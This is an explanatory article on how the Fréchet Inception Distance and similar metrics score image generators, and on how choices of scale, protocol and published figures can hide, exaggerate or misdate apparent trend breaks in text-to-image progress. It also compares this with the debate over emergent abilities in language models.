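# Why FID and similar image metrics can hide or exaggerate breaks in the progress of image generation

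## Image generators and how FID scores them

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how closely the output of an image-generating program resembles real pictures. It compares a large set of generated images with a large set of real ones and produces a single number. Lower is better, and zero would mean that the two sets have the same statistics. FID was introduced in 2017 and remained the standard score for image generators into the 2020s. Most of the numbers in the debate over whether text-to-image generation leapt ahead in 2021 and 2022 or kept improving at its earlier pace are therefore FID scores. How reliable they are as evidence in that debate depends on how FID works and on the kind of program its inventors wanted to grade.

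### The generators

An image generator is a neural network that turns random numbers into pictures resembling its training images. For several years the leading design was the generative adversarial network, or GAN. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) describes training a generator against a second network, the discriminator, which takes an image and outputs the probability that it came from the real collection. Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator to separate real from generated images better and adjusting the generator to make the discriminator err more often. In theory, training ends when generated images have the same distribution as real ones and the discriminator outputs one half for every image. In practice, the generator may map many different random inputs to the same few images, a failure called mode collapse. This matters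 for scoring because each image can look fine on its own even though the set lacks variety.

During a diffusion model's training, a program adds random noise to a real photograph in small steps until only noise is left, and the network learns to predict the noise in a partly noised image. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise step by step. Training is an ordinary prediction task, without the competing networks that must be kept in balance in a GAN. But generation is slow. Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021) reported in *GLIDE* that it took 15 seconds per image on a data-centre graphics processor, whereas a GAN needs a single pass through its network.

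A text-to-image model receives a caption, or prompt, along with the random numbers, and learns from pairs of images and captions. Diffusion models of this kind rely on guidance, a sampling setting that pushes images closer to the prompt at the cost of variety. Dhariwal and Nichol introduced the first form in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021), for models that draw a named class of object. A separate image classifier assesses the half-finished picture at each step, and the sampler nudges the picture in the direction that raises the classifier's probability for the wanted class. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, got rid of the classifier. They trained one network to predict the noise both with and without the class label. With a caption in the label's place, as in GLIDE, the sampler combines the two predictions like this:

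guided prediction = prediction without caption + s × (prediction with caption − prediction without caption)

The number s is the guidance scale. At s = 1 the formula gives the ordinary captioned prediction, and at s = 3 it triples the difference that the caption makes. Ho and Salimans dropped the classifier partly because using one might have improved scores by fooling the classifier that FID relies on. Nudging a picture along a classifier's gradient resembles an adversarial attack, a change designed to fool a classifier. Their own method produced a similar trade-off between quality and variety without a classifier, which counts against that suspicion.

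Until 2021 most text-to-image systems were GANs trained on MS-COCO (COCO), a collection of everyday photographs with captions. AttnGAN, DM-GAN and DF-GAN appear often in tables of results. OpenAI's DALL-E changed the scale of these systems in February 2021. *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* (Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI turned each image into a 32-by-32 grid of codes and trained a transformer, the architecture behind language models, to predict those codes one after another from the caption. The transformer had 12 billion parameters and learned from 250 million image-caption pairs from the internet. DALL-E was neither a GAN nor a diffusion model. GLIDE, which OpenAI released in December 2021, was a guided diffusion model with 3.5 billion parameters, trained on the same data as DALL-E with roughly the same amount of computation. DALL-E 2 followed in April 2022.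 *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022) describes its two networks. The first turns the caption into the list of numbers that CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, would use to represent a suitable image. The second, a diffusion model, turns that list into pixels. Google's Imagen followed in May 2022. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history of the field, describes its design as simpler than DALL-E 2's. According to *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan and colleagues, 2022), Imagen feeds the caption to a large language model trained only on text and passes the result to a chain of three diffusion models, which generate the image at 64, then 256, then 1,024 pixels across.

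### Scoring without an answer key

Image generators are harder to score than image classifiers, which can be checked against a correct label for each test photograph. As *Make-A-Scene* (2022) points out, one description fits many images and one image fits many descriptions, so a metric has to compare distributions of images rather than individual images. For example, a pixel-by-pixel comparison with a photograph of a green vase with red roses would give an excellent picture of the same subject a bad score for putting the vase on the other side of the table.

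Statisticians normally judge a model by the probability it assigns to real data it has not seen. A GAN only produces samples and gives no such probability. Goodfellow and colleagues estimated it by fitting a smooth density to the samples, but acknowledged that this method had high variance and worked badly in high-dimensional spaces. They wrote that more research was needed into how to evaluate models that can produce samples but not probabilities.

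The obvious alternative was to have people judge the images. In *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016) hired online annotators to tell generated images from real ones. The results depended on how the task was set up and how motivated the annotators were. They also changed drastically when annotators received feedback on their mistakes, because the annotators got better at spotting flaws, which made the generator look worse.

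Salimans and colleagues therefore proposed an automatic measure, the Inception Score. It uses Inception, a network trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection. For each generated image x, the network outputs a probability for every class y, written p(y|x). Averaging these over all the generated images gives p(y), the overall mix of classes. A good generator should do well on two counts. Each image should show a clear object, so that p(y|x) concentrates on few classes, and the images should differ from one another, so that p(y) spreads over many. The score combines the two:

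Inception Score = exp(average over x of KL(p(y|x) ‖ p(y)))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. If a generator draws the same convincing dog every time, each image's probabilities equal the average, so the divergence is zero. The score is then exp(0) = 1, the minimum. If it draws ten classes equally often and each image unmistakably belongs to one class, the score is 10. With 1,000 classes, the maximum is 1,000.

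A generator that repeated one stock picture for each class would reach the maximum Inception score, while real photographs score far lower. In *A Note on the Inception Score*, Barratt and Sharma (2018) computed the score for 50,000 of ImageNet's own validation images and got between 63 and 66, depending on the version of the network. The version mattered more on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, where the same 50,000 real images scored 9.7 with one copy of Inception-v3 and 10.9 with another, although the two copies classify ImageNet almost equally well. Barratt and Sharma noted that differences of this size could account for the advances that separated a "state-of-the-art" result from earlier work. An apparent break in a series of such scores can therefore result from a laboratory switching software.

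### The Fréchet Inception Distance

In *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) mainly wanted to make GAN training more stable, and they needed a measure for their experiments. They objected to the Inception Score because it never uses real images. It rewards clear, varied pictures, whether or not they look like the collection the generator should imitate.

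Heusel and colleagues based their alternative on the fact that two distributions are the same if every function in a sufficiently rich family has the same average under both. Checking every function is impossible, so they compared only two kinds of average, the mean and the covariance. They computed these on features from the Inception network rather than on raw pixels, so that the comparison would concern visible content. The computation has four steps.

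1. Resize every image, real and generated, to the input size of the Inception-v3 network, 299 by 299 pixels.
2. Run each image through the network and stop just before it names a class, at the last pooling layer. The 2,048 numbers found there are the image's Inception features.
3. For each set of images, compute the mean of every feature and the covariance of every pair of features. The mean is a list of 2,048 numbers. The covariance is a table of 2,048 by 2,048, which records how much each feature varies and which features rise and fall together.
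4. Put the two means and the two covariances into the formula:

FID = ‖m − mᵣ‖² + Tr(C + Cᵣ − 2(C Cᵣ)^½)

Here m and C are the mean and covariance of the generated images' features, and mᵣ and Cᵣ are those of the real images' features. The double bars with the exponent 2 denote the sum of the squared differences between the two means, taken feature by feature. Tr, the trace, is the sum of the entries on a table's diagonal. The exponent ½ denotes a matrix square root, the table that gives C Cᵣ when multiplied by itself. The first term grows when the average features of the generated images differ from those of the real ones. The second grows when the generated images' features vary too much, too little or in the wrong combinations.

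The formula is the squared Fréchet distance, also known as the Wasserstein-2 distance, between two Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions with those means and covariances. Heusel and colleagues chose the Gaussian because it adds the fewest assumptions of any distribution with a given mean and covariance. If each distribution were a heap of sand, and the effort of moving a grain were the square of the distance it moved, the squared Fréchet distance would be the least average effort per grain needed to turn one heap into the other.

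Suppose there is only one feature, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 among real images, and mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1.2 among generated ones. The first term of the FID is (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25. The covariance of one feature is its variance, so the second term is 1.2² + 1² − 2 × 1.2 × 1 = (1.2 − 1)² = 0.04. The FID is 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29.

A generated standard deviation of 0.8 would also contribute 0.04, so in one dimension too little variety raises the score as much as an equal amount of excess variety. A collapsed generator that always produced the value 0 would have the right mean but no spread, and would score (0 − 1)² = 1, more than three times the 0.29 in the example. FID therefore detects this crude form of mode collapse. However, different errors can produce the same score. A generator with the right mean and a standard deviation of about 1.54 would also score 0.29.

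An FID score is meaningful only relative to its reference images. In experiments by Heusel and colleagues, the best runs of one GAN design scored 12.5 on celebrity faces, 36.9 on CIFAR-10 and 57.5 on photographs of bedrooms. A drop from 20 to 10 is informative only if both scores use the same reference set and procedure.

### The original evidence for FID

To show that FID tracks image quality, Heusel and colleagues damaged real photographs on purpose. They took CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, computed the reference statistics on all of it, and compared these with the statistics of 50,000 randomly chosen portraits after adding a disturbance. They tried six disturbances, each at four levels, starting from none:

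- random noise blended over the picture, up to a share of 75%
- blurring
- five black rectangles at random positions
- a whirlpool distortion of part of the picture
- black and white specks on up to 30% of the pixels
- replacement of up to 75% of the portraits with ImageNet pictures

FID rose with each increase in distortion for all six types of image distortion tested. The Inception Score, converted into a distance for the comparison, fluctuated, stayed flat or, in the worst case, fell as distortion increased.

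This is good evidence only that FID scores rise with the amount of damage when the kind of damage stays the same. The tests do not establish that FID ranks different kinds of damage, such as a slight blur and a slight swirl, as a person would. Heusel and colleagues describe the result as agreement with human judgement, but they used the level of disturbance in place of human ratings. The comparison also put the Inception Score at a disadvantage. Barratt and Sharma later argued that the score misleads for any generator not trained on ImageNet, and celebrity faces were among the misuses they had seen. Noise, specks and black boxes are gross failures that spoil a whole picture. No test in the set resembles the mistakes at issue by 2022, such as swapping the colours of a red cube and a blue cube.

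### The COCO protocol

To score a text-to-image model, researchers need captions and real images for comparison, and COCO supplied both. In their April 2022 paper on DALL-E 2, Ramesh and colleagues called measuring FID on COCO's validation set "standard practice". Saharia and colleagues describe the usual version, which they call FID-30K. The researcher draws 30,000 captions at random from the validation set, the part of COCO kept apart from training, and has the model make one image for each. FID then compares these images with the roughly 40,000 photographs in the full validation set. The tables for GLIDE, DALL-E 2 and Imagen all give results for images 256 pixels across.

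Versions differ in details that can change the score by themselves. *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (2022), the paper on Google's Parti model, specifies 30,000 real images as the reference instead of the full set. Nichol and colleagues cropped the reference photographs to a square, whereas most earlier text-to-image work had squeezed them to fit. For GLIDE's published FID, they set the guidance scale to 1.5, which gave the lowest score. For their main human evaluation of guidance methods, they used 3.0, the scale that had done best with human judges.

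A larger difference is the training data. The GANs of the 2010s learned from COCO's own training images, which come from the same source as the validation photographs and share their subjects and style. DALL-E and its successors were tested "zero-shot", meaning without training on COCO's training set. FID measures closeness to COCO photographs, so a model trained on such photographs starts with an advantage that has little to do with general ability.

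LAFITE, a text-to-image GAN from November 2021, shows how large the advantage of training on COCO can be. In the table that Nichol and colleagues compiled, it scores 8.12 with COCO training and 26.94 zero-shot. GLIDE, from a month later, scores 12.24 zero-shot. That looks like a step back on a chart that mixes the two kinds of result, but it is less than half the previous best zero-shot score in the table.

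A model scored "zero-shot" on COCO may still have trained on some of its images. DALL-E's training data left out COCO's captions but contained about 21% of the validation images, because both collections drew on the same photo archive. Ramesh and colleagues recomputed DALL-E's score without the overlapping images and found no significant change. Nichol and colleagues did the same for GLIDE, whose score rose from 12.24 to 12.89, and they thought the smaller reference set could explain most of the rise. The overlap seems to have helped these two models little.

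Resemblance to COCO is harder to rule out, because a model can get it from other data. The protocol is still in use, and *Single-Transformer Latent Diffusion* (2026) raises this objection when reporting a zero-shot score of 18.74 for a model with 554 million parameters. Most of the model's training captions came from a set that averages 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) per caption, compared with 17 in COCO, and one of its image sources consists mainly of stylised art. The paper argues that both differences probably raise the model's FID. This explanation helps the paper defend a middling score, and the paper does not test it by retraining on plainer data. But the explanation does follow from the formula, because a model that draws superb illustrations from long descriptions will produce images whose features differ from those of everyday snapshots, and FID counts that difference as error.

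FID does not measure whether an image matches its caption. The captions determine what the model draws, but the formula uses only the features of the two sets of images. If someone shuffled the 30,000 generated images so that every one was paired with the wrong caption, the FID would stay the same.

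## What a trend break is, and how the choice of scale makes or removes one

A trend break is a jump in a measured series that is larger than the earlier rate of progress predicts. AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technologies for clues about AI, expresses the size of such a jump in years. The example in AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* is a technology that stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year. A new design takes it to 800. At the old rate the gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years, and only five have passed, so the break is 95 years. As a formula:

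break = (gain since the last record ÷ earlier gain per year) − years since the last record

Because of the subtraction, a field that stalls for a century and then makes all the missed progress at once has no break. The group counts breaks of more than ten years as moderate and more than a hundred as large. It requires at least two earlier data points, since a rate can't be calculated from one. A researcher chooses which period to use for the earlier trend, decides whether to treat that trend as a straight line or an exponential curve, and judges whether the new point clearly departs from it.

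AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) collected such cases to estimate how likely AI is to make a sudden jump on the way to human-level ability. Among 38 technological trends picked because they looked likely to contain breaks, it found ten events that clearly put a trend more than a century ahead of its earlier course. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, argues in its textbook that continuous progress gives more warning of new capabilities and more time to prepare safety measures and regulation. The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* distinguishes a discontinuous takeoff from one that is fast but continuous. A break in text-to-image generation in 2021 or 2022 would be a recent case from within AI, if the scores can establish that it happened.

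A faulty metric can hide, exaggerate or misdate a trend break. It hides a break when images improve abruptly but the score changes at its usual pace or more slowly. It exaggerates one when the score jumps although images are improving at their usual pace. It misdates one when images do improve abruptly but the score moves earlier or later. Detecting a hidden break requires a metric that can still register improvement. Correcting an exaggerated one requires a metric that changes less abruptly or a steadier procedure, and correcting a misdated one requires checking which models the series contains.

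### A steady climb on a bending scale

An invented example shows how a score can do this without any error in measurement. Suppose that the true quality of images rises by exactly one step a year. Suppose also that the score, like FID, is better when lower, and that it can never fall below 3, the value that real photographs get. Each step of quality halves the distance that remains:

score = 3 + 32 × (½)^quality

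| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Score | 35 | 19 | 11 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3.5 |

Every year brought the same improvement, but on a chart the score falls by 16 points in the first year and by half a point in the last. Someone who saw only the chart would conclude that the field had advanced quickly and then stalled.

Now suppose a new method in year 6 raises quality by three steps, from 5 to 8. That is three years of progress in one, a break of two years. The score falls from 4 to 3.125, a drop of 0.875, which is smaller than the previous year's one-point drop, so the break does not show up in the score. Even a perfect generator could only have matched the previous year's drop, because in this example the distance left to the floor always equals that drop.

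Subtracting the floor from the score before taking the logarithm restores the break. The remainder halves every year until year 5, then falls to an eighth of its year-5 value in year 6. That is three years' worth of halvings in one year, which gives the correct break of two years. Taking the logarithm of the whole score, so that equal percentage falls count as equal progress, does not restore the break. By AI Impacts' formula, year 6 then lies 0.4 years behind the trend.

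This remedy depends on knowing the floor precisely. If an analyst assumed a floor of 2.5 instead of 3, the same data would give a break of 0.4 years. A floor of 3.1 would give a break of 4 years, so an error of a tenth of a point can double the break when scores are near the floor.

### The COCO scores

The most often cited scores for text-to-image models come from Nichol and colleagues' table in the GLIDE paper and Saharia and colleagues' longer one in the Imagen paper. Both tables give the same COCO FIDs for models trained on COCO: 35.49 for AttnGAN (November 2017), 32.64 for DM-GAN (April 2019), 21.42 for DF-GAN (August 2020), 9.33 for XMC-GAN (January 2021) and 8.12 for LAFITE (November 2021). The dates are when the papers first appeared online. For zero-shot generation, Nichol and colleagues report about 28 for DALL-E (February 2021), 26.94 for LAFITE and 12.24 for GLIDE (December 2021).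 Saharia and colleagues add 10.39 for DALL-E 2 (April 2022) and 7.27 for Imagen (May 2022).

These numbers support three different histories, depending on which models are counted. Across all the models, the record FID falls from 35.49 to 9.33 by January 2021 and then only to 7.27 by May 2022, so the period of the supposed leap looks like a plateau. Among the zero-shot models alone, FID falls by about 21 points in those same months. Among the COCO-trained models alone, the largest drop is 12 points in five months, and it comes with XMC-GAN, a GAN that appeared a month before DALL-E.

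AI Impacts' formula converts these impressions into years. The table below measures the earlier rate from the first model in each series to the last one before the jump. A minus sign means the model was behind the trend.

| Model | Series | Change in FID | Months | Break, raw FID | Break, logarithm of FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DF-GAN | COCO-trained | 32.64 to 21.42 | 16 | 4.2 years | 5.8 years |
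| XMC-GAN | COCO-trained | 21.42 to 9.33 | 5 | 1.9 years | 4.1 years |
| LAFITE | COCO-trained | 9.33 to 8.12 | 10 | −0.7 years | −0.5 years |
| Imagen | pooled record | 9.33 to 7.27 | 16 | −1.1 years | −0.7 years |
| GLIDE | zero-shot | 26.94 to 12.24 | 1 | 10.3 years | 15.2 years |

For example, the earlier rate for DF-GAN comes from the 2.85-point gain between AttnGAN and DM-GAN over 17 months, or about 2 points a year. At that rate, DF-GAN's gain of 11.22 points would have taken 5.6 years. It took 16 months, which puts DF-GAN 4.2 years ahead of the earlier rate. The Imagen row treats everything after XMC-GAN as one step, to show the whole disputed period at once.

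Switching from raw to logarithmic FID changes the size of every break in the table, and more than doubles XMC-GAN's, but it never turns a break into a lag or a lag into a break, whereas switching to a different series does. Between January 2021 and May 2022, the pooled record falls behind its trend on both scales, while the zero-shot series contains the only break in the table that passes AI Impacts' ten-year mark.

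The lag in the pooled record is partly an effect of the raw scale. The COCO-trained models had been improving by 8.3 points a year up to XMC-GAN. A straight line at that rate would have taken the record below zero by the spring of 2022, which is impossible for an FID, so progress on this scale had to slow however good the images became. A logarithmic trend never reaches zero. It predicts 5.3 for May 2022, and Imagen's 7.27 is still about nine months behind. If real photographs would score two or three points, subtracting that floor before taking logarithms leaves Imagen seven or eight months behind. There could still be a hidden break, because the pooled record compares Imagen's zero-shot score with those of COCO-trained GANs.

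GLIDE's ten-year break is equally fragile. It rests on two earlier models whose scores differ by about one point, and Nichol and colleagues give the score for one of them, DALL-E, only as "∼28". *LAFITE* (2021), the paper on the GAN of that name, gives it as 27.50. Using 27.50 instead of 28 nearly halves the earlier rate of progress and lengthens GLIDE's break from 10 years to almost 20. Saharia and colleagues list DALL-E at 17.89, probably by mistake, since *LAFITE* reports an Inception Score of 17.90 for DALL-E beside its FID. If 17.89 were correct, LAFITE would not have set a record, GLIDE would have only one earlier record to follow, and the formula would no longer apply. GLIDE's score is a drop whichever figure is used, but two earlier scores from very different kinds of model barely establish a trend, so the drop is weak evidence of a departure from one.

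The GAN years are no firmer. *LAFITE* lists AttnGAN at 33.10 and DM-GAN at 27.34, several points better than the other two tables do. With those values the early GANs improve twice as fast, DF-GAN's break on raw FID shrinks from 4.2 years to about a month and a half, and XMC-GAN's grows to 2.4 years. The largest break in the series moves from August 2020 to January 2021, a misdating caused by nothing more than a choice between published tables. (Papers also disagree about DF-GAN's own score.)

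### The dispute over sudden abilities in language models

Researchers have had a similar argument about language models, with progress measured against model size instead of time. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that these abilities seem to appear suddenly mainly because of how researchers score the answers.

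Their argument starts from the observation that a model's average error in predicting the next token, or piece of text, falls smoothly as the model grows, so the probability p of getting one token right rises smoothly too. Suppose a test asks for a sum with a five-digit answer and gives a point only if all five digits are correct. If the digits are roughly independent, the chance of a point is p⁵. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the test score rises from 3% to 8%, 17%, 33% and 59%, while the average number of correct digits rises from 2.5 to 4.5 in steps of 0.5. All-or-nothing scoring can therefore make a steady improvement look like a sudden new ability.

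Schaeffer and colleagues tested this by having models of the GPT-3 family multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Performance jumped when the researchers counted only exact answers, but improved gradually when they counted how many tokens needed correcting. With a larger test set, they found that even the small models answered correctly more often than chance. These models had seemed unable to do the tasks because the original test set was too small to distinguish their low success rates from zero.

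They also examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. In a hand-labelled list, emergent abilities appeared under only four of its 39 preferred metrics, and two of those four accounted for more than 92% of the cases. One of the two gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only when the model's most probable option is correct. For the LaMDA models, the jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far a model's stated probabilities are from the truth.

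The last experiment is the closest to image generation. Schaeffer and colleagues made small networks trained on images appear to jump in ability by choosing sharper metrics. Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* reports that nobody had claimed emergent abilities for large vision models, and that vision researchers do not use the harsh metrics common in language research. A gentle metric such as FID avoids creating false jumps, but it can also hide real ones if it flattens near a floor. A test that passes a picture only if every object, colour and count in the prompt is right would behave like the five-digit sum, and scores on it could leap even if each detail improved steadily.

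In reply, Wei argued in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that the harsh metric is often the one people care about. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. Wei also pointed to tasks where smoother measures still jump. In transliteration into the phonetic alphabet, for example, the prediction error itself has a kink. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, objected in Quanta Magazine (2024) that the abilities remain unpredictable as long as nobody can tell in advance which metrics will jump and when.

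*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, disputes the count of metrics. Schaeffer and colleagues flagged possible emergence by dividing the full range of a model family's scores by the typical difference between one model size and the next. The survey objects to a threshold of 100 for this ratio. Four models that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get a ratio of only 8.5, although most people would call the last step a jump. This objection weakens the automatic count but not the hand-labelled one.

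Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) gave the most substantial reply in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models of different sizes on the same data and compared them by training loss, the average prediction error. On four hard tests of exam questions and mathematics, every model scored at the level of guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. The turning point remained when they scored the two exam tests with smooth measures, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score. The Brier score fell somewhat before the threshold, which they attribute to changes that do not always reflect better answers.

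Du and colleagues describe the improvement past the threshold as gradual, so their result is a change of slope, not a jump, which is what AI Impacts means by a trend break. It does show that a smooth metric need not give a straight line, so Schaeffer and colleagues' mechanism cannot explain every case. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts Schaeffer and colleagues' warning about thresholds and still reports abrupt changes with continuous measurements. The question was still open in *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026).

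### Which scale is the right one

The size of AlexNet's jump in image recognition depends on the scale used to measure it. AlexNet, a neural network, won the ImageNet classification contest in 2012 with an error rate of 16.4%. In the two previous years, every team had mislabelled at least a quarter of the images. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts the jump at three years of progress on the raw error rate, four on its logarithm and six on its reciprocal. AI Impacts considers the raw rate the least plausible scale, because cutting the error rate from 50% to 49% should be easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. The contest had only two earlier years of data, which was too little to show which scale was right.

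Even a long record may not settle whether a trend has a break. AI Impacts found eleven breaks of ten to a hundred years in the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships between 1637 and 1876 when it treated growth as linear or exponential. A hyperbolic curve, which steepens faster than any exponential, fits the same data with no break above ten years. The civilian steamship Great Eastern is about 400 years ahead of the exponential trend and 11 years ahead of the hyperbolic one. An analyst who chooses the curve after seeing the data can find one flexible enough to fit almost any jump.

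FID has no natural scale either. It is a squared distance, so its square root is as reasonable to use as the raw number. On the square-root scale, DF-GAN's break is 5.0 years and XMC-GAN's is 2.8, between the raw and logarithmic results. All these scales rank the models identically, but they differ in how large they make each improvement, and the size of a break depends on that. The formula for FID doesn't determine whether going from 30 to 20 is as great an advance as going from 10 to 7.

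The right scale depends on the question being asked and can't be determined from the metric alone. For a designer who needs a usable picture, the right scale may be a threshold that separates usable pictures from unusable ones, and a sudden jump across it is real, much as Wei argues for arithmetic. For someone asking whether research suddenly sped up, a better scale is one on which steady effort previously produced steady progress. Raw FID can't be such a scale over long periods, because a steady decline would eventually take it below zero, which is impossible. The logarithm of FID's distance above its floor comes closer, but it requires an accurate value for the floor and becomes erratic near it.

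Even a suitable scale does not explain why a trend continues. In a forum discussion of Schaeffer and colleagues' paper, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, one commenter objected to trend lines of the kind AI Impacts draws. The commenter argued that progress "is made out of stacked sigmoids", S-shaped curves that each level off, and someone must invent the next method for it to continue. Go programs had stagnated before AlphaGo, so a line drawn through AlphaGo and its predecessors hides how much the progress depended on a new approach. Similarly, the pooled COCO record shows no jump from GANs to diffusion models, but this is little evidence of how far GANs alone would have improved.

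### Joining several tests into one index

If a single metric flattens out, harder tests can take over where it stops. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has built an index on this idea, though for language models and not for image generators. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. They assumed that each score follows an S-shaped curve:

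score = σ(a × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty and a is the test's steepness. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. A program then searches for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the scores. Two models that were scored on different tests can still be compared through other models that were scored on both tests.

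This helps prevent hidden breaks, because a model that scores 99% on an easy test may score 20% on a hard one, where further gains still show. But the S-curve is itself a choice of scale. Ho and colleagues chose it for its simplicity, and with a steepness of 1, a rise from 50% to 73% counts as the same amount of progress as a rise from 73% to 88%. They also had to set the units themselves, by fixing one test's difficulty at 0 and its steepness at 1.

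Epoch AI describes its published version of the index as linear, so a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on it, but adds that other things people care about may not rise linearly with it. In an example from Ho and colleagues, the length of task a model can complete, measured by the time people need for it, grows roughly 40-fold with each unit of their capability scale. A straight line on the index is therefore an exponential curve in task length, so a rise that looks routine on the index can look explosive when plotted as task length.

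Ho and colleagues also searched their index for an acceleration and found that the best models' yearly progress rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units in April 2024, a factor of 1.95, just short of their threshold of 2. When they ran the same search on simulated data without any acceleration, it still detected one 38% of the time on average. They recommend using the search to flag possible accelerations, which then need other evidence. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fits several curves to its series, including straight lines, lines with one bend, exponentials and hyperbolas, so that its conclusion does not depend on assuming one of them. Changing the index is another safeguard. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI, repeated its main capability comparisons on two other scales and found that the direction of the results did not change.

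For image generators, an index that combines tests would have little data linking GANs to diffusion models, which is where the dispute lies. Tests can only be joined through models scored on several of them, and Ho and colleagues dropped every model with three scores or fewer. In the tables of *LAFITE* and Saharia and colleagues, COCO FID is the only measure reported for both AttnGAN and Imagen. An index built from those tables would have to connect the GANs to the diffusion models through that one score, so any flaw in the score would also affect the index.

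## What FID sees in an image and what it ignores

FID assumes that Inception features capture what people notice in an image, and that the mean and covariance of those features adequately describe a whole set of images. If either assumption fails, the score can change even when the images look the same, or fail to reflect changes in them.

### Features made for naming objects

Inception-v3 was trained only to tell ImageNet's classes apart, so its training did not reward recording details that don't help with that task. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) stress that the features are close to the class labels, since a single layer of weighted sums turns them into class scores. When they computed the Fréchet distance on the class scores instead of the features, for successive snapshots of a GAN in training, it rose and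 fell almost exactly in step with FID.

Jia, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* that training for recognition discards information about quality. A good classifier recognises a dog in both a sharp photograph and a blurred one, so training pushes its features to stay the same when sharpness, texture or local detail changes, even though these matter to people judging a picture. Each Inception feature is also an average over an 8-by-8 grid across the picture, so it does not record where anything is. The loss is only partial, since FID rose with blur and noise in tests by Heusel and colleagues.

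Kynkäänniemi and colleagues studied which parts of an image affect FID most. Because FID is calculated only for large sets of images, they computed the statistics of 49,999 generated images in advance, added one more, and measured how strongly FID responded to changes in the network's activity at each cell of the grid. This gave them a heatmap of the added image. They did this for images from StyleGAN2, an Nvidia GAN trained on the 70,000 portrait photographs of the FFHQ collection.

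ImageNet has no class for people or faces. In most of the portraits, the sensitive areas were outside the face, on whatever object Inception had classified the picture as, such as a seat belt, a bow tie or an academic cap. The average over 50,000 generated portraits showed the same pattern. As a check, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues added noise to the half of the pixels marked as important in the heatmaps. This raised FID more than adding noise to the other half.

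The mismatch is smaller where ImageNet has suitable classes. It has several for cats, and in generated cat pictures the heatmaps mostly covered the cat, though a washbasin in the background could also affect the score. COCO is a harder case because its photographs often show several objects. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues cite an earlier finding that FID responds mainly to one object in such pictures, probably because Inception was trained on photographs with a single label each.

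### A lower FID from the same generator

If FID depends so heavily on ImageNet classes, matching the classes alone should lower it. In a simple first test, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues counted how often Inception assigned each class to 50,000 real portraits, then kept drawing StyleGAN2 portraits until the counts matched. FID fell from 5.30 to 4.70.

For a stronger test they generated 250,000 portraits with the same StyleGAN2 model. A program gave each portrait a weight and adjusted the weights to make FID as low as possible. They then drew 50,000 portraits at random, with the weights as probabilities, so that some portraits could appear more than once. The generator itself did not change. FID fell to 1.78, and they measured the same selection with three other networks:

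| Network that supplies the features | How it learned | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 (FID) | ImageNet classes | 5.30 | 1.78 | −66.4% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet classes | 6.11 | 3.85 | −37.0% |
| SwAV | images without labels | 1.42 | 1.24 | −12.7% |
| CLIP | images with captions | 2.76 | 2.64 | −4.3% |

The gain shrinks as the network's training moves away from ImageNet classes, whereas a real improvement should have shown up in every row. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues saw no clear difference between random samples taken before and after the selection. Portraits with very high weights had visible flaws about as often as those with very low weights, so the program had not simply thrown out the bad pictures.

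Because this procedure minimised FID directly, it did not show whether the classes were responsible. To find out, the researchers repeated it while matching only the list of each portrait's most probable classes. FID dropped steeply as the first few classes on the list were matched and settled slightly above 1.78, while the CLIP distance hardly changed.

The CLIP distance can fall sharply when images improve, so a fall of 4.3% is small by its standards. In another comparison from the same paper, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that it fell by about 40%, and the images did look better.

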